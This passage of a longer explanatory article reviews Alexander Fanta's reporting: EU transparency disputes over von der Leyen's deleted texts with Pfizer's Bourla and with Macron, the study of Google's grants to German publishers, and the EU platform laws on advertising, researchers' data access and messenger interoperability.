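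O'Reilly found maladministration in January 2022 and recommended a proper search. EU law defines a document by its content, whatever its medium, so a text message about the Commission's work can qualify. The Commission did not carry out the search, and in July she closed the case without changing her criticism. She could not compel the Commission to search, and nobody outside it learned whether the texts still existed.

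Fanta did not go to court, but the New York Times and its journalist Matina Stevi did after the Commission told her it held no such texts. Her separate request covered January 2021 to May 2022. The General Court annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025).

EU courts presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies holding a document. Stevi and her newspaper overcame that presumption with evidence that the texts had existed, including interviews with von der Leyen and Bourla. The Commission then had to plausibly explain why it could not find them, and it failed. It had not made clear whether the texts had been deleted by somebody or automatically by the phone, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones.

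Dataharvest credits Fanta's complaint with sparking the affair, widely known as Pfizergate. The New York Times had revealed the texts before Fanta requested them. His complaint then led to the first official finding that the Commission had searched for them in the wrong way, and the Times later won the court case.

Neither the finding nor the judgment reveals what von der Leyen and Bourla wrote. They might have used the texts to settle a price or only to arrange phone calls. Suspicion is reasonable when a public official negotiates by text and her office cannot say what became of the messages, but that suspicion is not evidence that Pfizer got better terms.

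### Macron's message on Mercosur

On 30 January 2024 Politico reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had sent von der Leyen a text about the EU's planned trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc. France opposed the agreement. Fanta, by then at Follow the Money, asked for the message the next day.

The Commission promised a reply by 21 February, then by 13 March, and then wrote that its departments were "still consulting". Fanta heard nothing more for over a year. The Ombudsman's staff later inspected the file and found that the Commission's secretariat had passed the request to von der Leyen's private office on 2 February, received no response, and sent no reminders. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that its departments were still consulting.

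He appealed on 14 May 2025, the day of the Pfizer judgment, and quoted the court's demand for a precise explanation of how the Commission had searched. On 28 July the Commission confirmed that Macron had contacted von der Leyen through Signal on 28 or 29 January 2024, but it no longer had the message because her phone deleted such messages automatically.

The Commission said it had not kept the message because the rules did not require anyone to register a text that repeated France's known position and had "no particular administrative or legal effect". It also said that its guidelines recommended automatic deletion to prevent leaks. According to Eunews (2025), von der Leyen and her chief of staff, Bjoern Seibert, had themselves judged that they did not need to register the message.

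Fanta objected that it can matter when a president repeats a position in a private message to the head of the Commission. He also saw a contradiction, because the Commission allowed staff to use Signal only for information that was not sensitive, and a leak of such messages could do little damage. The Commission's argument has some merit, since hundreds of trivial messages on a stolen phone can reveal more than any one of them. But the Commission could reduce that risk by copying important messages to an archive before the phone deletes them. Its representatives said that this already happens, which leaves people to decide which of their own messages are important.

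The message may have been deleted before Fanta asked for it, depending on the Signal timer set on von der Leyen's phone. Signal's preset timers run from 30 seconds to four weeks. A one-day timer would probably have deleted the message before his request arrived, but with a one-week timer it was probably still there when her office received the request on 2 February. The Commission refused to reveal the setting, citing security.

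Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor as European Ombudsman, addressed the case in her *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, dated 3 June 2026. She could not rule out that the phone had deleted the message after the request arrived, nor could she establish when the Commission had searched for it. She found maladministration in the handling of the request, above all in the 15 months of inaction. The Commission had argued that Fanta left his request "dormant" by not appealing sooner. Anjinho replied that an institution has to answer even when it is late.

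Anjinho did not rule that the deletion itself was improper. The Commission's rules on disappearing messages are part of the package that Access Info Europe and De Capitani are challenging in the General Court, and she would not pre-empt the judges. She formally recommended that the Commission track requests involving commissioners' private offices and avoid undue delays. She also suggested that it preserve any document as soon as somebody requests it, and keep messages between commissioners and national leaders or ministers for a reasonable time.

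The European Commission replied on 25 August 2026. Any changes it makes will come too late to preserve Macron's message. The Commission may be right that he only repeated himself, but Anjinho pointed out that such a claim is very difficult to verify without proper records. The deletion proves that the Commission failed to keep a record the public had reason to want, but it does not show whether the message affected the negotiations or whether anyone meant to hide it.

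## Google's payments to the press and the laws on large platforms

Fanta also made access requests for his study of Google's payments to the press, but most of its evidence comes from a database of grants and from interviews. In *Google, the media patron*, Fanta and Dachwitz (2020) examined how the money had affected the independence of German news organisations, which report on Google and depend on it for readers and advertising. Ingo Dachwitz, Fanta's colleague at netzpolitik.org, contributed equally to the study.

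The Otto Brenner Foundation, the research foundation of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, funded and published the study in cooperation with the German Trade Union Confederation. The union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation supported its publication. The study ends with a call for more debate on public funding for media innovation. Trade unions would probably welcome that call, but readers can check the grant figures without agreeing with it.

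Fanta had benefited from Google's money himself, as the study's introduction discloses. Google paid for his fellowship at the Reuters Institute and his stay at NZZ in the autumn of 2017. He began the research by asking what Google gained from this funding. NZZ also received a grant, and Veit Dengler, chief executive of its parent company until 2017, chaired the council that awarded Google's larger grants. A former fellow might go easy on Google or be anxious to prove that he hasn't. The second risk is greater here because the study is critical throughout.

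### From a French dispute to a European fund

In the early 2010s, publishers in Germany and France wanted Google to pay for showing extracts from their articles. Both governments planned an "ancillary copyright" that would let publishers charge for these extracts, and Google threatened to drop French sites from its search results. In February 2013, President François Hollande and Google's Eric Schmidt signed a compromise under which Google would put 60 million euros into a fund for French publishers' digital projects. The publishers had demanded 70 million in compensation.

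Two years later, Google modelled its Digital News Initiative on the French fund. The initiative offered European media a 150 million euro innovation fund, training for journalists and talks about Google's products. The EU's incoming digital commissioner, Günther Oettinger, had recently proposed a copyright levy on internet companies.

Madhav Chinnappa, the Google manager responsible for the initiative, told Fanta and Dachwitz that the pressure had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Dengler had told Fanta in 2018 that the initiative was also a public relations instrument. Together with the timing, these statements are good evidence that Google was trying to calm a political dispute, but they don't show what happened in newsrooms.

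### Counting the grants

The study had five research questions: how Google's funding programmes came about; how German media benefited from the grants; how they benefited from Google's events, training and fellowships; how far newsrooms relied on Google's products; and how all these ties threatened their independence.

Google published a web page on each project but usually gave only a size category for the funding (up to 50,000, 300,000 or 1 million euros). Fanta and Dachwitz used software to collect the pages in 2018 and 2020 and found 645 projects, slightly fewer than the 662 Google counted. They searched for the exact sums and wrote to recipients, but obtained figures for only 295 projects. Some recipients cited business secrets, and others claimed that Google had required them to keep silent, although the fund's terms contained no such rule.

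For the remaining projects, the authors estimated the grant at 40,000, 200,000 or 515,000 euros, based on the known grants in each category. They also sorted recipients into six types, such as commercial media, non-profit media and universities, and projects by purpose, such as automation or fact-checking.

Their estimates add up to 140.4 million euros, close to the 140.7 million that Google reported. This is good evidence that the averages are right, but the figure for any one publisher could still be wrong by hundreds of thousands of euros.

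The study's figure of over 200 million euros for European journalism since 2013 includes running costs. Google allocated 210 million to the French and European funds, and about 197 million of that went to projects. More than a fifth of the projects in the European fund belonged to organisations outside journalism, such as software firms and think tanks.

### Who received the money

Commercial media received an estimated 73 per cent of the European fund and non-profit media 5 per cent. Germany got more than any other country, with 21.5 million euros for 92 projects. Of its 28 grants above 300,000 euros, 19 went to commercial media, two to the public broadcaster Deutsche Welle and one to the non-profit newsroom Correctiv. Smaller grants went to the cooperative newspaper taz (110,000 euros) and the reader-funded magazine Krautreporter (60,000 euros).

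Of the ten largest German recipients, only Der Spiegel disclosed all its grants. It spent 689,116 euros on data analysis for football coverage and 850,000 euros on technology for audio journalism. Only ranges and estimates were available for the other large publishers.

| Publisher | Possible total (euros) | Best figure (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| DvH Medien (Handelsblatt, WirtschaftsWoche, Tagesspiegel, Zeit Online) | 1.7–5.75 million | about 3 million |
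| Der Spiegel | disclosed in full | 1.54 million |
| Funke Mediengruppe | 0.7–2.6 million | about 1.5 million |
| Gruner + Jahr | 0.65–2.3 million | about 1.2 million |

The study's closing summary lists DvH, Funke and Gruner + Jahr as receiving between 3 and 10 million euros each. This appears to be a slip, since the three ranges add up to roughly that amount. The authors also estimate that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung received about as much as Der Spiegel. But the newspaper's one large grant was 500,000 euros and its two others could not exceed 300,000 each, so its total was at most 1.1 million.

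Fanta and Dachwitz conclude that the fund reinforced existing inequalities and that "the rich get richer". The rules may have helped established companies, because Google paid at most 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized project and the applicant had to cover the rest. But the distribution of money could also reflect who applied. Google received 5,154 applications and kept the unsuccessful applicants' names confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether small publishers were turned down or seldom asked for large sums.

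The authors also count only four regional publishers among the recipients of the 28 large German grants, which seems too low. They did not count the company behind the Augsburger Allgemeine, a regional daily, although it is on their list, and the Funke and DuMont groups own many regional papers.

### Dependence and goodwill

Between January and March 2020, the authors interviewed 14 managers and 11 journalists at German media organisations. Fifteen of the 25 worked for organisations that had received Google grants. The authors promised not to attribute statements to named people or companies, but more than half of the 30 managers they approached declined, mostly because they did not want to discuss the subject publicly.

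None of the 25 interviewees reported that Google had tried to influence coverage through its grants. Those at organisations without grants had not heard rumours of any such attempt, and several at funded organisations pointed to critical articles about Google that they had published.

Fanta and Dachwitz propose a less direct influence. Publishers come to depend on Google for readers, advertising income and money for experiments, while grants, fellowships and conferences create goodwill. An editor who has received several grants might then hesitate over a story hostile to Google, even if nobody at the company asks them to. They took part of this idea from research on charitable foundations that fund journalism. That research found little direct interference but a gradual alignment with the funder's priorities.

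Four of the journalists thought close ties could soften criticism of Google. One imagined colleagues deciding not to "go overboard" because the company had given them so much. But only one of the four appears to have worked for an organisation with a grant, and the journalists at funded organisations said their own work was unaffected. Those who feared self-censorship were therefore mostly predicting how other people would behave. The denials are also weak evidence, since people may not notice or admit that they are censoring themselves.

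The evidence that media companies depend on Google's products is better, though it comes from a small survey. Of the 173 companies the authors contacted, 22 replied. All 22 used at least one Google product, 18 used its tools to analyse their audience and 15 used its advertising services. A publisher that turned down every grant would still need most of these products. One manager said his company had stopped using Google Analytics, which measures website traffic, after receiving a grant, and that Google had not objected.

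The study did not analyse newspapers' coverage of Google, so it cannot measure whether the grants affected it. That would have required comparing how funded and unfunded newspapers wrote about Google before and after the grants. The best comparison group would be publishers that reached the shortlist of 1,315 applications but narrowly missed out, but Google did not name them. The trade union and foundation leaders who wrote the foreword to the German original, Dachwitz and Fanta's *Medienmäzen Google* (2020), conceded that there could be no "proof" that the money limited anybody's independence.

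### Lobbying through the press

There is firmer evidence that Google used its relations with publishers to lobby. In June 2018 the Financial Times reported that Chinnappa had emailed a group of publishing managers in the Digital News Initiative. He argued against an EU-wide ancillary copyright and suggested that anyone who felt strongly contact their member of the European Parliament. Google replied that the group had asked for its position.

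Google also confirmed to Fanta and Dachwitz that it supported European Innovative Media Publishers, a platform that opposed the new right. Almost all the media organisations listed as the platform's supporters had received grants. Google also cited its partnership with publishers while opposing new rules on disinformation at a meeting with Commissioner Mariya Gabriel in February 2018. Fanta and Dachwitz obtained Commission documents about the meeting through access requests.

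Google used the initiative in these ways but lost its main fight, which was over the ancillary copyright. The large publishers' associations kept lobbying for the right, and the EU adopted it in 2019. Publishers and Google both opposed strict limits on online tracking in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. The publishers had their own advertising income to protect and would probably have opposed the limits even without grants.

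### How Google and the publishers answered

Chinnappa placed the initiative "somewhere in the middle" between philanthropy and self-interest. He said Google benefits from a healthy supply of news, and he rejected the idea that it could capture the media, arguing that good journalists protect their independence whoever supplies their technology. Google pointed out that recipients kept the rights to their inventions and did not have to use its products. Outsiders held most of the seats on the council that awarded the larger grants, though Google had final approval under the terms.

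Most managers at funded publishers praised the programme as quick and free of interference, and several said they could not have afforded their projects without it. One manager objected that nobody asked whether Microsoft, which ran the company's office software, influenced its articles. That is a fair point about dependence on suppliers, but Microsoft was charging for a service, while Google was giving money away. The head of a regional publisher, which had taken a grant under an earlier manager, said that accepting Google's money would create an immediate conflict of interest.

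Three days after the German edition appeared, Google published a final report on the fund with totals for each country. Google had told the authors months earlier that the report was coming, so the study may not have prompted it. The English edition uses the new figures.

### From grants to licence fees

Google had already changed how it paid the press. In 2018 it announced the worldwide Google News Initiative, worth 300 million dollars, but set aside only about 30 million for publishers' own innovation projects. Other parts of the initiative promoted Google's products more directly, including 25 million dollars for news formats on YouTube. In 2020 Google began licensing articles from selected publishers in Germany, Australia and Brazil through a programme called News Showcase.

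In January 2022 Fanta reported that Google would keep Showcase articles out of its general search results in Germany, according to *Alexander Fanta*. Google hoped this would persuade the German competition authority that the programme did not distort competition between publishers. The authority later allowed the programme with restrictions. In a later article, listed on another page of *Alexander Fanta*, he reported that publishers elsewhere were collecting millions for the use of their articles while little reached the German press, and that journalists were the main losers.

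Unlike a grant, a licence fee pays for something Google uses. But a publisher that relies on a privately negotiated fee could have as much reason to avoid offending Google as one that relies on a grant. In a later book chapter, Dachwitz and Fanta cite an estimate that Google took in more than 11 billion euros in Germany in 2021. Its German innovation grants from 2016 to 2019 total about 0.2 per cent of that sum. Google could easily afford to buy goodwill on this scale, and its influence over publishers probably comes more from search traffic and advertising than from the grants.

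In September 2022 netzpolitik.org analysed thousands of results from Google News, which Google promised would be trustworthy and reliable. The investigation, which appears on Fanta's author page, found Chinese state propaganda and right-wing blogs known for false reports alongside reputable outlets. Such a test is a good way to check a company's promise because it does not rely on what people say about their own motives. However, its results depend on the search terms, and they do not show how many readers saw the dubious sources. The test also did not examine whether Google's grants influenced newspapers.

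### Personalised advertising

While the press was arguing with Google over money, the EU was negotiating two laws on large platforms, which it adopted in 2022. The Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal content, advertising, and risks to users and society. The Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for the largest platforms. Fanta's listed articles on these laws mostly explain drafts, votes and unresolved questions rather than the lobbying.

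The Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act required platforms to label advertisements and explain why a user was seeing them, but it still let companies choose advertisements based on people's behaviour online. Some members of Parliament wanted to ban this practice, which would have protected privacy but threatened the main source of income for companies such as Meta.

According to *Alexander Fanta*, Fanta reported in December 2021 that the text taking shape in Parliament would restrict data collection for advertising, but that lawmakers did not dare to impose a real ban. Parliament took a stricter position the next month, opposing advertising based on people's religion, political views or sexual orientation and seeking to make tracking easier to refuse.

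The final law bans platforms from using such sensitive data to target advertisements, and from showing children advertisements based on profiling. Other personalised advertising remains legal. The ban has had some effect. In 2024, after campaign groups complained, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people based on the groups they had joined on the site, which could reveal sensitive information.

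The Digital Markets Act requires the largest companies to get users' consent before combining their data from different services. Meta offered people a choice between consenting and paying for a version without advertisements. The Commission ruled that this was not a free choice and fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025. Meta then agreed to offer EU users advertisements that use less personal data, starting in January 2026.

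### Researchers' access to data

Researchers who want to know whether a platform spreads hatred or makes politics more polarised need data that only the company holds. The Commission's draft would have given university researchers access to this data. Civil-society researchers feared they would be excluded, and platforms worried about trade secrets and users' privacy.

In 2023, after the law was adopted, Fanta wrote about how researchers might use this right and noted that key questions were still open, according to *Alexander Fanta*. The final law also extends the right to non-profit organisations that carry out scientific research. Applicants must study risks to society in the EU or ways of reducing them, show that they are independent of commercial interests, and protect the data. A national regulator vets each application. This is usually the Irish regulator, because many large platforms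 have their European headquarters in Ireland. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the information.

The detailed rules came into force only in October 2025, so in 2026 the procedure for internal data is still new. The law gives researchers a separate, simpler right to data that is public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing access to such data.

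### Messages between different apps

People often stay with WhatsApp because their friends use it, so a better messenger has trouble attracting users. Parliament wanted the Digital Markets Act to make the largest services exchange messages with competitors, which the Commission's draft did not require. Security experts warned that connecting encrypted services could weaken them or make it harder to know who had sent a message.

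In the summer of 2023, Fanta reported that Meta, Google and other companies had developed a common encryption standard that could let different apps communicate, but that important questions remained unanswered. A common standard can protect messages sent between apps, but the companies still have to agree on how to find users, verify their identity and block spam.

The final law requires a dominant messaging service to connect with smaller providers that ask, without weakening its encryption. The obligation first covered text, pictures and files sent between two people, then group chats, and must extend to calls by September 2027. Smaller services do not have to take part, and users decide whether to turn the connection on.

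The obligation covers Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. In November 2025 WhatsApp announced its first connections in Europe, with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. It built them on the encryption protocol it already used rather than the common standard Fanta had described. The better-known apps Signal and Threema have declined to connect because they consider it a risk to their users' privacy, so people who leave WhatsApp for either one still cannot use it to message friends who stayed.
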